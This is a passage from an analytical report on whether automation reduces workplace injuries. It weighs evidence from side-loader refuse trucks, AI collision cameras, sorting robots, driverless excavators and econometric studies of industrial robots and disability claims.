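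All of these figures come from the city, which has won awards for the programme and has an interest in its success. *Syracuse Department of Public Works Receives Two APWA Awards* (2026) explains that the city also redesigned the collection routes. In 2024 the city began letting injured employees return to lighter duties while they recovered, which cut the cost of claims across the city. This policy makes the costs hard to interpret, but it would not prevent shoulder injuries. The tippers probably did prevent most of these injuries, because a drop from 17 to one is too large to put down to chance and shoulders are what a tipper should protect.

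The benefit to other parts of the body is less certain. Before the carts arrived, sanitation workers had more than 300 slips, falls and strains a year. A tipper doesn't prevent falls on ice, and slips, trips and falls were still the city's main type of injury. They cost nearly $950,000 in claims across all departments from 2023 to 2025.

Rochester, also in New York, made a similar change in 1992. The number of working days its collectors lost to injury each year fell from 1,948 to 698, according to *Rochester Gets A Lift From Automation* (De Roze, 1996). Compensation costs fell by 52%. But Rochester also went from two collections a week to one, and crews no longer had to fetch waste from back yards. If lost days had halved along with collections, they would have fallen to 974. The actual figure was 28% lower, and some of that further improvement must have come from less walking, since each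 worker now covered 6.6 miles a day instead of 13. The city also cut 26 positions, which reduced the number of workers who could be injured.

Houston County, Alabama, reports the most dramatic result for trucks with automatic lifts. Its sanitation department used to have about 20 medical cases a year. By July 2018 it had gone 1,000 days without one, according to Government Fleet's *Safer Trucks Reduce Accidents for Ala. Sanitation Dept* (2018). At the old rate, there would have been about 55 in that time. The new trucks needed one worker instead of two, which might account for half of the fall. Workers may also have become reluctant to end the streak by reporting minor injuries.

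Evidence from companies and insurers is thinner. *Using Equipment to Keep Associates Safe*, from the US hauler Granger Waste Services, states that 70% fewer injuries occur on a side loader, but does not explain how the company calculated this. *Solid Waste Collection Truck Injuries*, from CIRSA, an insurance pool for Colorado municipalities, recommends automated collection where feasible, but this is advice rather than claims data. The then head of the industry association SWANA told Waste360 that compensation claims had fallen at both public and private operators, but gave no figures.

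The best comparison, Wills's 2011 dissertation *A comparison of worker risk of injury*, found no clear benefit from side loaders. It used 2007 records from one of the largest US waste companies, covering 345 local facilities that collected household waste. Some facilities used many more side loaders than others, and Wills compared each facility's share of side loaders with its number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers. Facilities with a larger share did not have significantly lower rates, even after Wills adjusted for workers' age, experience and weekly hours.

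Side loaders may still protect workers. Wills reports some reduction in risk, though too little to rule out chance. A facility with 50 workers would typically record only two or three injuries a year, so a moderate benefit would be easy to miss. The data also covered whole facilities, so Wills could not check whether the injured people worked on side loaders. Still, if a side loader made each worker 70% safer, facilities that used only side loaders should have had noticeably lower injury rates.

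### When a crew of three becomes one driver

The city reports and the dissertation may both be right, because they measure different things. Cities count all the injuries in a department, while Wills counted injuries per worker. The two are related like this:

Injuries per household = injuries per worker × workers per household

Suppose a city has 100 trucks serving 300,000 households. Each truck has a crew of three, and 5 in 100 workers get hurt each year. The city then replaces each crew with one driver in a side loader. The table shows what happens if the driver's risk is the same as a collector's, half as high or twice as high.

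| | Workers | Injuries a year | Per 100 workers | Per 100,000 households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew of three | 300 | 15 | 5 | 5.0 |
| One driver, same risk | 100 | 5 | 5 | 1.7 |
| One driver, half the risk | 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| One driver, twice the risk | 100 | 10 | 10 | 3.3 |

The city can truthfully announce that injuries have fallen by two thirds even if the job is as dangerous as before for each remaining worker. Total injuries would fall by a third even if the job became twice as dangerous. This effect may explain part of Granger's 70% drop. If Granger's rear loaders carried three people and its side loaders one, injuries per truck would fall by 67% with no change in the risk to each worker.

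A supporter of the proposal can fairly reply that its purpose is to put fewer people in danger, but how far it does so depends on what happens to the other 200 workers. If they move to jobs with the private-industry average of 2.3 injuries per 100 workers, they will have about five injuries a year between them, and the total will fall from 15 to about 10. If the city sends them to its landfill and the 2025 landfill rate applies, they will have about nine, and the total will hardly fall.

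Labour can fall even further than in this example. Seymour, a US city with 6,300 households on its routes, replaced three rear loaders and their crews of three with two side loaders and two drivers, according to Waste360's *Automatic for the Hauler*. The old trucks had needed five full days a week, while the new ones were back before noon. If a morning round counts as half a day, the work fell from 45 worker-days a week to about five. Nobody lost their job, because several workers retired and the city reassigned the others. The public works director expected the labour savings to cover the extra cost of the trucks and bins within 18 months. Those savings would justify the purchase even if the trucks prevented no injuries.

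The injury rate per worker is the one that matters to someone deciding whether to take the job. A city choosing between trucks should also consider injuries per household, and add any injuries to the workers it moves to other jobs.

### Injuries from the arm

Side loaders also bring their own dangers. In 2022 a worker in British Columbia was helping to collect Christmas trees with a side loader when the arm suddenly retracted and crushed the worker against the truck. The worker survived with serious injuries. WorkSafeBC, the province's workplace safety agency, found that the employer knew trees could jam the machine but had relied on experienced workers to deal with jams instead of training them in a safe method.

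A mechanic in California died in a similar way while looking for a fault in a recycling truck. According to the CDC's *A Mechanic Dies When He is Crushed by the Hydraulic Arm*, the employer had bought the arm seven months earlier, and the mechanic had not yet received the manufacturer's training on it. The arm that killed him spares collectors from lifting, but a count of injuries among collectors would leave out his death.

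Drivers can also die in accidents that don't involve the arm. In San Jose, a driver operating a truck from the right-hand side fell out on a turn, and the truck ran him over. ISHN, a safety magazine, reports that a safety chain across the cab opening was unusable because a part was missing.

These cases do not show how common such accidents are, but they are probably rarer than the back injuries and falls that side loaders prevent. All three had cheap remedies: a procedure for clearing jams, training before the first repair and a working chain.

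Simple changes that cost far less than a new truck can help crews on the older trucks too. After a motorist struck and killed a refuse truck driver in North Carolina, the city automated its business routes and kept the displaced workers in new crews. It also told the remaining rear-loader crews to work only from the kerb side, away from traffic, according to the CDC.

### Collision warnings and the Mesa trial

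Republic Services, one of the largest US waste companies, had a warning system in more than 13,000 trucks by 2024. The system monitors the driver for inattention and the road for hazards, and sounds an alert in the cab. The company's injuries fell by about 9% in a year, and Resource Recycling attributes part of the drop to the system.

Republic's injury rate is modest evidence in favour of collision warnings. According to Waste Dive, it fell from 3.5 to 3.2 per 100 workers between 2023 and 2024, while the rate for waste collection as a whole rose. But these rates include strains and cuts, which a collision warning cannot prevent, and Republic was free to choose which of its safety measures to highlight. Companies' safety claims also call for caution because Republic's rival WM reported 6% fewer injuries since 2023, even though its rate of recordable injuries and illnesses rose from 3.08 to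 3.23.

Mesa, Arizona, is testing a newer system on three of its 90 refuse trucks. According to ABC15, a local television station, each truck has five to seven high-definition cameras, and AI software looks for people and objects in its path. An alarm also sounds if the driver sets off with the mechanical arm still out, a risk introduced by the arms themselves. City officials gave safety as the main reason for the trial and were particularly concerned about children, who like to watch the trucks.

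The trial can show whether the cameras withstand the heat and dust, how often the alarm goes off for no reason, and whether drivers start to ignore it. Three trucks are too few to show whether the system prevents accidents. Mesa had 95 damage claims involving its refuse trucks from June 2024 to April 2026, or about 0.55 per truck per year. At that rate, three ordinary trucks would have one or two claims in a year, and about one time in five they would have none, so a year without claims would be very weak evidence that the system works. The trial can show even less about serious injuries, because they are rarer.

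A larger trial could give clearer evidence. If Mesa fitted the system to half the fleet and the system halved those trucks' claims, they would have about 12 claims in a year and the other trucks about 25. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference. The city would have to assign trucks to routes at random, because a truck on narrow streets with parked cars will hit more things whatever equipment it has.

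### Robots in sorting plants

After collection, recyclable waste goes to a sorting plant, where machines and people separate it as it moves along conveyor belts. The people pick out items by hand, including glass, needles and batteries that can catch fire. A sorting robot has a camera above the belt, software that identifies each item and an arm that picks it up. Sorting looks much easier to automate than emptying bins in a street, because the robot stays in one place and the waste comes to it.

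Even so, industry interviews in *Robotic Sorting and Artificial Intelligence in Material Recovery Facilities* (Haldankar and Schumacher, 2026) point to a move away from robotic arms, which were too slow and unreliable and had trouble gripping the waste. Plants increasingly use the AI on its own to check the quality of sorted material and monitor the facility. As Moravec's paradox would suggest, recognizing a crushed bottle has turned out to be easier for machines than picking it up.

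The robotic arm mattered most to the workers. A camera that measures how much plastic is in the paper may earn the plant a better price, but somebody still has to reach in and take the plastic out. Detection could improve safety if it spotted a battery in time to stop the belt. Interviews cannot show how many plants have switched from arms to cameras, and better grippers might reverse the switch. For now, sorting plants have a higher injury rate than waste collection, and detection, the most successful use of AI in these plants, does little to reduce it.

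### Alone in the cab

Side loaders also take away much of the variety and company that collectors value. Instead of walking, lifting, riding and talking to colleagues, the driver repeats one task. In Seymour, each driver works alone and has about 630 bins to empty in a morning, or about one every 29 seconds if the work takes five hours.

A side loader may therefore make the job safer but duller, whereas the proposal is meant to relieve people of both danger and tedium.

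Some workers are happy with the trade. In Conception Bay South, the Newfoundland town where the collector needed stitches, the town council planned to introduce side loaders over a couple of years, and the union pushed it to go faster. The collector remembered days of throwing 14 tons by hand and was glad that the arm now did it. He still had contact with residents because he got in touch when they put a bin out wrongly. Jordan wrote the account for the union, and it quotes only people who supported the change. Still, the union was asking for automation, and it did so from a secure position, much like the Swedish miners, because its members were employees of the town.

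A city could give drivers more variety by rotating them between side loaders and the crews that collect bulky items. On their days with the crews, drivers would work alongside other people again, but they would also have to lift heavy items in the street again.

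## Earthmoving: what driverless excavators do and whom they protect

Driverless machines have got further in earthmoving than in refuse collection. Since August 2026, excavators with nobody in the cab have done paid work on US construction sites. They do bulk digging, the most repetitive part of an operator's job. But most of the people who die on excavation sites are on the ground, and taking the operator out of the cab protects them much less than it protects the operator.

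### How a driverless excavator works

An excavator that digs by itself has to measure the shape of the ground. Cameras and lidar scan the area, and software turns the readings into a height map. Every scoop changes the ground, so the machine has to keep scanning. It tracks the bucket the same way machine guidance does.

The machine also needs a plan of the finished surface. At the US company Bedrock Robotics, a site manager sets the plan before work starts. *ExT* (Zhai, Terenzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Swiss university ETH Zurich whose plan includes a maximum depth. The software has to fill the bucket without digging deeper than that.

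Next, the software chooses where the bucket should enter the ground and how far it should travel before lifting. Moving the arm is difficult because hydraulics respond with a delay and soil resists unpredictably, so repeating the same movement every time works badly. *From Target Selection to Digging* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared a learned digging movement with a fixed one on a scaled-down excavator. The learned movement lifted 6.52 kg per scoop, compared with 2.68 kg for the fixed one.

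To load a truck, the excavator has to find the truck bed, which is never in quite the same place, and swing the full bucket over it without hitting anything. It has to watch for people the whole time and stop if anyone comes too close.

Cameras and lidar cannot detect objects underground. The ETH system learned to detect from the arm stalling that the bucket had hit a hidden rock or pipe. It then opened the bucket and backed out. This protects the excavator, but the bucket may already have broken a gas pipe, so someone still has to locate pipes and cables before digging starts.

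### From engineered steps to learned digging

Engineers used to divide the job into parts. *AES* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier system from the Chinese technology company Baidu, with separate programs for perception, planning and control. One program recognized rocks after training on 4,000 examples. Another located the truck by matching the lidar scan to a 3D model engineers had made in advance. The system learned where to dig, and partly how to move, from recordings of human operators, so it was not entirely hand-built.

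Baidu's excavator took 25.0 seconds to fill and empty its bucket, against 23.6 seconds for a skilled operator, but it scooped more each time. By Baidu's figures, it would move about 15% more material per hour. It also worked for 24 hours without help at a waste plant, where the dust could be toxic and the pile could collapse. This is the kind of dangerous work that the proposal would put first. However, Baidu ran these tests itself and had not yet tried the machine in snow or ice.

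Newer systems learn more of the job from examples. In *Bedrock Robotics announces autonomous excavation milestone*, Bedrock's chief executive, Boris Sofman, told Oitzman (2025) that the company's engineers trained a model on large amounts of data to imitate the best operators, instead of writing instructions for operating an excavator. He said the model produces a path for the machine much as a language model produces words.

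The ETH system learned from about 450,000 training examples, fewer than 0.5% of them from human operators. Other programs produced the rest in simulation, which partly makes up for the shortage of robot data. The trained model then worked on a real excavator without further training. It completed six cycles averaging 36 seconds, and the bucket landed on average about 11 cm from the chosen digging points.

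The main advantage of this approach may be that machines can learn new tasks more easily. In simulation, a model already trained to dig and move the arm was given 1,000 examples of dumping soil, and then succeeded at that task 96% of the time. A model with no earlier training succeeded 12% of the time after training on the same examples.

An excavator can use a learned model and still keep engineered safeguards. *IL-ACT* (Heydari Shahna, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a 30-ton excavator in which a learned model proposes movements, and conventional software corrects them and makes sure the arm has room to stop. The researchers have tested it only in simulation.

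### Bedrock's excavators in Arizona, Nevada and Texas

Former engineers from the driverless car company Waymo founded Bedrock in 2024. Its equipment consists of a rack on the cab roof with lidar, satellite positioning and eight cameras, and a computer inside the cab, according to Equipment World's *Bedrock Robotics Deploys Industry's Largest Supervised Autonomous Excavator Test*. Installation takes a few hours.

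The largest early trial was on a 130-acre factory site in Phoenix, Arizona, with the contractor Sundt Construction. By November 2025, Bedrock's excavators had moved more than 65,000 cubic yards of earth and rock under human supervision, loading it into trucks driven by people. Sundt planned to move about 700,000 cubic yards in all, and its project manager estimated that Bedrock accounted for about 10% of equipment use, according to ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project*.

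Moving 65,000 cubic yards is not much work for an excavator. At the rate of the short ETH test, one machine would need about 520 hours, or roughly six weeks of 12-hour days. Bedrock had several machines in Phoenix, some much larger than ETH's. The trial was good evidence that the system could load trucks on a working site, but weak evidence of how much it could do in a year.

In August 2026, Bedrock announced that its machines were working without operators. The sites included a water treatment plant in Nevada with Sundt, a large earthwork project in Texas with Champion Site Prep, and a 1.2-million-cubic-yard project with Zachry Construction. That volume is for the whole project, not Bedrock's share of it. Kevin Peterson, the company's technology chief, said the machine monitors its own progress and calls for help if it gets stuck (Oitzman, 2026, *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator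 deployments take off*).

Sofman told the trade publication Construction Dive that the sensors cover every direction, which removes human operators' blind spots. The excavator works only in conditions the company has approved, and it stops if it detects a fault. If a person comes too close, it stops and waits until the area is clear, according to Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026).

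No physical barrier separates the excavators from the rest of the site. Sofman has pointed to geofencing, a virtual boundary that the machine may not cross, as a protection for people. But people can still walk across that boundary, so their safety also depends on how reliably the machine detects them.

In October 2026, Bedrock raised $600 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion, more than double its February valuation, according to *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers* (Dina, 2026). The company said its number of customers had more than doubled since 2025.

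Evidence about performance is much thinner. Bedrock says its machines are approaching human productivity, which implies they have not reached it. The Rundown's *Bedrock’s autonomous excavators target construction’s operator shortage* notes that the first deployments are too small and too short to settle how reliable the machines are. Press coverage from August to October 2026 does not report how much the operator-free machines move per hour, how often they stop or what the work costs. Nobody independent of the company seems to have published these figures or a record of injuries and near misses.

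A clean safety record would not yet mean much. Bedrock Robotics' *Advanced Autonomy for the Built World* advertises "tens of thousands of hours in the field", much of it presumably with a supervisor on board. If the total is 50,000 hours, that equals 25 years of full-time work. At the 2024 death rate for US construction equipment operators, the chance of even one death among human operators in that time would be about 1 in 340. Records of near misses, such as times when the machine detected a person late, would give useful evidence much sooner.

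### Built Robotics and Gravis Robotics

Built Robotics, an older US company, has concentrated on pile driving and trenching for solar farms, according to Sacra's investor research report *Bedrock main rival to Gravis*. ENR reports that the engineering company Bechtel has used Built's excavators to dig trenches on solar projects in Texas, and has used autonomous pile drivers on other projects. Solar farms suit driverless machines because the same task recurs over a large open area with few people around.

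Gravis Robotics, a Swiss company that also automates construction machines, raised $200 million from the Japanese investor SoftBank on the same day that Bedrock announced its machines with empty cabs. The investment shows confidence in the technology, but it isn't evidence of how much earth the machines have moved.

*New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (Thibault, 2026) reports that for years the most successful construction robots were small, adaptable machines for repetitive tasks. Driverless excavators are far bigger, but they have also started with repetitive work.

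### What the machines had not yet taken on

Peterson described the August work as clearing earth, preparing for foundations and making rough cuts ahead of more detailed digging. In October, Haydon, an Arizona contractor using the system on a remote Texas site, planned to test it on trenches and on larger excavators. Move the Needle points out that a trench has to follow a set line and shape, which makes different demands on the machine from bulk digging. Night work was also a future goal.

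Bedrock markets its kit as an addition to machines contractors already own, but in August its operator-free excavators were all new machines that the company had fitted out and tested at its headquarters. Peterson expected the kit to be running on customers' equipment by the end of 2026. Using existing machines matters for adoption because a contractor with 50 excavators will not replace them all to get rid of the operators.

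Bedrock wants a driverless excavator, bulldozer, grader and trucks to work as a team, but no driverless machines worked together at Phoenix, where people still drove the trucks.

Automation has therefore begun with the dull part of the job. Sundt's innovation director described the Phoenix work as nearly the same task 12 hours a day, seven days a week, and its project manager said the best operators were not interested in such monotony. That is the employer's account, but it fits what operators report about repetitive motions. Operators who no longer sit in the cab also avoid the daily vibration. These benefits are real regardless of how many deaths the machines prevent.

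### Deaths in the cab and on the ground

Bedrock begins its safety case by noting that construction accounts for 7.5% of US workers and 20% of work deaths. But those deaths include roofers who fell and electricians who were electrocuted, so the case depends on how people die in earthmoving and how many of them a driverless excavator could have saved.

*Heavy equipment and truck-related deaths on excavation work sites* (McCann, 2006) gives the most useful breakdown, using US death records for specialist excavation contractors from 1992 to 2002. Of 481 deaths, 90 happened on highways. Machines and trucks on construction sites killed 253 people, and cave-ins killed 76. The table shows where those 329 people were and whether an empty excavator cab would have helped.

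| Where the person was | Deaths | Would an empty excavator cab help? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a machine or truck | 112 | Yes, if it was an excavator |
| On foot near the machine they operated | 20 | Often, if it was an excavator |
| On foot, other workers | 82 | Only if the excavator detects people better than an operator does |
| Maintaining a machine or truck | 34 | No |
| In or on a vehicle but not operating it | 5 | Rarely |
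| In a cave-in | 76 | Only if nobody has to enter the hole |

About 64% of these people were on the ground. The two groups of deaths may overlap slightly. The data are also more than 20 years old, so the shares may have changed, but the basic pattern is plausible because people still work on foot around the machines.

An empty cab most clearly protects operators from overturns, which killed 57 of them, more than any other single cause. But only 9 of those deaths involved backhoes and other excavating machines. Bulldozers accounted for 18 and loaders for 10, and Bedrock has not automated either. Sixteen of the 57 died while driving machines on or off trailers, and that danger remains if a person still does the driving.

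Backhoes and other excavating machines were involved in 63 deaths. In 26 of them, an object such as a bucket, its load or the falling machine struck the worker. Machines that reliably detect people could prevent some of these deaths, whether or not an operator is in the cab. Excavators may account for a larger share of machinery deaths in other countries. In South Korea, they were involved in 121 of 632 deaths from construction machinery and equipment between 2009 and 2015, more than any other type, according to *Development of Unmanned Excavator Vehicle System for Performing Dangerous Construction Work*.

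The trucks that haul the soil away are at least as dangerous. They were involved in 64 of McCann's 253 machine and truck deaths. *Dump truck-related deaths in construction, 1992-2007* (2011) counted 829 deaths across all US construction. Of the people killed, 336 were operating a dump truck, mostly on public roads, and 343 were on foot. Automating only the excavator leaves nearly all of this danger in place. Driverless trucks already work in some mines, but a construction site has more people on foot.

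### Trench collapses and buried lines

Even if driverless excavators had prevented all 63 deaths that involved excavating machines, they would have saved fewer people than cave-ins killed. According to CDC's *Preventing Trenching Fatalities*, a cubic yard of soil can weigh more than 3,000 pounds, about as much as a small car, and the walls of a trench can fall before anyone can climb out.

Excavator operators sit above the trench, so the people at risk are usually the workers who climb in to lay pipes or cables. In July 2025, a worker died in a 25-foot-deep trench in Kansas City, Kansas, where a crew was installing fibre-optic cable, according to Equipment World's *12 Trench Collapse Deaths in 2025 So Far; OSHA Urges Increased Safety* (2025). A driverless excavator could have dug that trench, but the trench would have been no safer to enter.

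Buried lines also endanger people in the trench. ISHN's *Digging deeper* reports that cables have electrocuted workers and that one worker drowned when a broken water main flooded the trench. An operator outside the machine is safer if the bucket hits a live cable or a gas pipe, but moving the operator doesn't protect the crew nearby.

Builders have long had simple ways to protect workers from trench collapses. They can slope the walls back, brace them (shoring), or put workers inside a steel trench box (shielding). US rules require one of these methods in trenches deeper than 5 feet, according to ISHN's *Can You (Safely) Dig It?*. The federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA (2026), also tells employers to inspect trenches every day and keep excavated soil at least 2 feet from the edge.

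Often the problem is that nobody uses the protection. In Jarrell, Texas, two men died in 2022 in a trench 23 feet deep and 34 inches wide, with three unused trench boxes on the site. In Connecticut, a worker for Sound Construction died in a 12-foot trench in December 2023. *Trench Collapse Deaths Ring Out the Old Year* (Barab, 2026) reports that when OSHA reinspected the company, it again found workers without adequate protection and issued a $1.2 million citation.

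Stricter enforcement may have reduced trenching deaths, but the figures are hard to interpret. *Trenching Injuries, Citations and Penalties in Construction* reports that OSHA recorded 39 deaths in trenching and excavation work in 2022, up from 15 in 2021. After OSHA told inspectors to check any open trench they saw, deaths fell to 15 in 2023 and 13 in 2024, according to BlueHive's *OSHA Issues $4.8M in Trenching Penalties After Two Fatal Collapses* (2026). Those totals are close to the 2021 level. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures differ, peaking at 40 deaths in 2022, up 60% from the year before, Michigan Public (2024) reports. By Barab's count, deaths rose again to 17 in 2025.

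Trench protection would save fewer lives in some kinds of earthmoving than in others. At US road construction sites, collapses caused only 4% of worker deaths from 2011 to 2022, while dump trucks caused about 20%, according to SafetyWorks Maine.

### Cheaper protections for people near the machines

McCann recommended keeping people out of a marked zone around heavy machines and using spotters for anyone who has to work inside it. Such a zone protects people whether or not the machine has a human operator. Of the 42 workers on foot struck by a vehicle, 18 died when it was backing up. A spotter or a camera can reduce that danger.

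Bedrock's automatic stop applies the same idea, with the advantage that nobody has to remember the rule. An excavator with a human operator can have one too. *Vision-Based People Detection System for Heavy Machine Applications* describes a camera system for operated machines, much like the collision warnings on refuse trucks, so a contractor could buy the detection system and keep the operator.

Automatic stops also slow the work. If people came too close ten times an hour and each stop lasted two minutes, the excavator would lose a third of its working time. A remote site with few people on foot avoids this problem, but the machine also protects fewer people there. The stops would matter most for safety beside a trench full of pipe layers, where they would also disrupt the work most.

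For operators, seat belts compare well with automation. McCann judged that belts might have prevented at least a quarter of the 57 overturning deaths, or about 14. Removing the operators from every excavator would have prevented at most 9 deaths. But at least 13 of the operators were not wearing a belt, and the best safety argument for driverless excavators is that their protection does not depend on operators' habits.

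Cheap digging might also make trenches safer. A trench 10 feet deep and 3 feet wide with vertical walls has a cross-section of 30 square feet. Sloping both walls back at 45 degrees raises that to 130 square feet, so the contractor has to dig out more than four times as much soil. If driverless excavators made digging much cheaper, more contractors might slope the walls instead of risking a collapse. Narrow city streets have no room for the slopes, so a trench box is still the practical choice there.

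## What studies of robots and injuries have found

Refuse collection and earthmoving have produced too little data to settle whether replacing people with machines prevents injuries. Factories have used robots for decades, so economists have been able to compare injury records in places with many robots and places with few. Most find that robots reduce injuries. They disagree about deaths, though, and they mostly studied factory robots.

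### Comparing places with more and fewer robots

The studies do not count the robots in each town. They estimate the number from each industry's robots nationwide and from where that industry's workers lived before robots were common. Economists call the result robot exposure and measure it in robots per 1,000 workers. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health*, use this formula, which they took from earlier work on robots and jobs:

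E = Σ l × (R ÷ L)

For each industry, l is the share of the area's workers it employed in 1990, R is the number of robots it has nationwide, and L is its national workforce in 1990, in thousands. Σ means adding up the results for all industries.

Suppose that over ten years car makers add 50 robots per 1,000 workers and food manufacturers add 2. Suppose also that two towns differ only in how many people make cars.

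| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in car making | 7% | 1% |
| Workers in food manufacturing | 25% | 25% |
| Rise in robot exposure | 0.07 × 50 + 0.25 × 2 = 4 | 0.01 × 50 + 0.25 × 2 = 1 |
| Fall in yearly injuries per 100 workers | 1.5 | 0.9 |

Injuries fell in both towns, perhaps because safety improved everywhere, so the fall in Town A alone is weak evidence that robots prevent injuries. But Town A gained three more robots per 1,000 workers than Town B, and its injury rate fell by 0.6 more per 100 workers. This suggests that each extra robot per 1,000 workers prevents 0.2 injuries per 100 workers. A real study makes this comparison across hundreds of areas.

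One problem is that US car makers may have bought robots because business was booming, and a boom also brings overtime and inexperienced recruits, who may get hurt more often. To get around this, researchers use robot adoption in Europe as a stand-in, which economists call an instrumental variable. European car makers did not buy robots because of conditions in any particular US town. The researchers predict each US area's exposure to robots from European adoption and the area's industries in 1970, then check whether injuries fell more where predicted exposure rose more.

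The method still works only if nothing else made injuries fall faster in car towns. If car makers everywhere had improved their safety training in the same years, the estimate would wrongly include the benefits of that training. As a partial check, Gihleb and colleagues looked at earlier years and found that injuries had not fallen faster between 1996 and 2001 in the areas where exposure rose most between 2005 and 2011.

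### Fewer injuries in factories

Gihleb and colleagues used about 446,000 yearly injury records from US workplaces, mostly in high-hazard industries, for 2005 to 2011. An increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers reduced injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 workers, or 16%. The number of robots per 1,000 workers rose by only 0.37 in that time, which would explain a fall in injuries of about 5%. The effect came from manufacturing.

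These are injuries per worker, so the fall does not simply reflect a smaller workforce, as it may in some of the cities that bought side loaders. But a robot could lower the rate by eliminating a dangerous job without making the remaining jobs safer.

The benefit was mainly in the less severe injuries. Cases that led to time off work, lighter duties or a change of job fell by 20%. The most serious of these, in which the worker had to stay home, did not clearly fall. Employers may report these cases unreliably, so this is not firm evidence that robots fail to prevent serious injuries.

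In Germany, the same researchers followed 6,228 people between 1994 and 2016, tracking how their health changed as the industries that had employed them in 1994 added robots. A rise of one standard deviation in exposure to robots (a measure of how much exposure typically varies) reduced the risk of disability by 5% and the chance of having a very physical job by 4%.

Christian Gunadi and Hanbyul Ryu (2021) used Americans' own reports of their health. According to Gihleb and colleagues, they found that a 10% increase in robots was associated with about 10% fewer low-skilled people reporting poor health. This estimate is suspiciously large because US exposure to robots rose by more than a quarter between 2005 and 2011, so robots alone would have cut poor health in this group by about a quarter in six years.

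*Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (Altindag, Taha and colleagues, 2026) cites a South Korean study by Hyejin Kim (2026), which found that robots reduced workers' compensation claims per insured worker, especially claims for permanent disabilities. A 2023 Bank of Korea report, apparently an earlier version of Kim's work, covered 2010 to 2019. It found that adding 9.95 robots per 1,000 workers reduced the number of injured workers by 8% and disability benefits by 16.9%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *As Industrial Robot Adoption Increases... Industrial Accidents Decrease, Health Conditions Improve*.

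The effect per robot is about 15 times as large in the US as in South Korea. The first robots may take over the most dangerous tasks, so that later ones have less effect. South Korea had 932 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2020, compared with a global average of 126, so it may have passed that stage. Alternatively, the US estimate may include the effect of something else that changed in manufacturing towns.

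South Korea uses many robots, but its rate of fatal work injuries, 4.57 per 100,000 workers, is more than three times Japan's (Lee, 2023, *Robots can reduce workplace injuries by 8%*). Factory robots do little to prevent deaths elsewhere, such as on construction sites.

### Disagreement about deaths

Four studies cover deaths as well as injuries. *Robot Adoption and Occupational Health* (Filomena and Principe, 2025) covers Italy and uses adoption in Japan and South Korea as the stand-in. *The impact of robots on workplace injuries and deaths* (De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic, 2025) covers European industries. Luo and colleagues compared Chinese cities and summarized their results in VoxDev's *How robots have improved worker safety in China* (2025). *Automation and Diverging Health Risks* (Ang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares 33 US states.

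| Study | Place and years | Injuries or accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filomena and Principe | Italy, 2008–2018 | Fewer, particularly among men | Fewer, particularly among men |
| De Simone and colleagues | Europe, 2011–2019 | 1.96% fewer for 10% more robots | 0.066% fewer for 10% more robots |
| Luo and colleagues (VoxDev) | China, 2013–2019 | Robots explain 68.5% of the fall | Robots explain 71% of the fall |
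| Ang and colleagues | United States, 1996–2010 | 0.9% fewer for 10% more robots | 1.3% more for 10% more robots |

Ang and colleagues estimate that robots in the US prevented about 33,000 nonfatal injuries a year but added 42 deaths, and that these deaths cancelled 14% to 27% of the economic benefit.

Robots themselves can hardly have killed that many people. Ang and colleagues cite a review of US death records that found only 41 robot-related deaths from 1992 to 2017. They point to a rise in deaths involving tools and equipment, but that category includes ladders. If the effect is real, most of it must be indirect. Perhaps some factory workers who lost their jobs to robots moved into more dangerous work, such as construction. That would weaken the case for the proposal, because automation would then move the danger from one group of workers to another. The result needs confirmation because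 the data cover only 33 states, many of which had few deaths.

The Chinese estimate is too large to accept without question. If factory robots explain 71% of the fall in deaths across whole cities, then stricter enforcement and changes in mining and construction, where robots were rare, can explain little of it. However, Luo and colleagues found the same pattern after excluding cities with a lot of mining. They also checked the cities' official figures against a household survey and internet searches about injury compensation, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

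The size of the effect is uncertain in Europe too. *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?*, an International Federation of Robotics article about the same European research, reports that the growth in robots was associated with reductions of 4.3% in deaths and 3.2% in injuries. Deaths fall more than injuries in these figures, but in the working paper deaths hardly fall at all.

The European gains appeared only in high-tech industries and in countries with strong worker protections, a finding more relevant to refuse collection and earthmoving. Robots did not improve safety in low-tech industries, where a large share of accidents happen and companies adopt new processes mainly to cut costs, according to Social Europe's *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies*.

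### Fewer applications for disability insurance

Injury records miss much of the slow damage that physical work does to the body. Some of it may show up later in applications for Social Security Disability Insurance, the US federal programme for people whose health keeps them from working. Altindag and colleagues used confidential records of these applications for 557 commuting zones, which are local labour markets. For each zone, they compared the application rate in 2004 with the rate in 2016:

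Change in application rate = a + b × change in robot exposure + effects of other local conditions + unexplained part

The other conditions included education, the mix of industries, unemployment and competition from Chinese imports. The estimate of b, the effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers, was about 8 fewer applications a year per 100,000 working-age residents, or roughly 0.75% of all applications.

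Altindag and colleagues turned this into money in four steps:

1. Exposure rose by 2.32 robots per 1,000 workers in the average zone, which implies 8.2 × 2.32, or about 19, fewer applications per 100,000 residents.
2. Across the 191 million working-age people in these zones, that makes about 35,000 fewer applications a year.
3. An extra application costs the government about $97,600 on average, including health insurance through Medicare. About 42% of such applications succeed, and the payments can last for years. The total is therefore about $3.4 billion.
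4. Dividing by the 203,000 robots added gives about $17,000 per robot per year.

The $17,000 is the present value of all the future payments that one year's missing applications would have led to, not cash the government saves each year. Sampling error alone gives a range of $5,400 to $27,900, and the true value also depends on how many of the missing applications would have succeeded.

Even the low end matters for the argument about external costs, because the benefit goes to taxpayers and a company that buys a robot has no reason to count it. If the robots caused the fall in applications, this benefit could justify some public support for machines that prevent disability.

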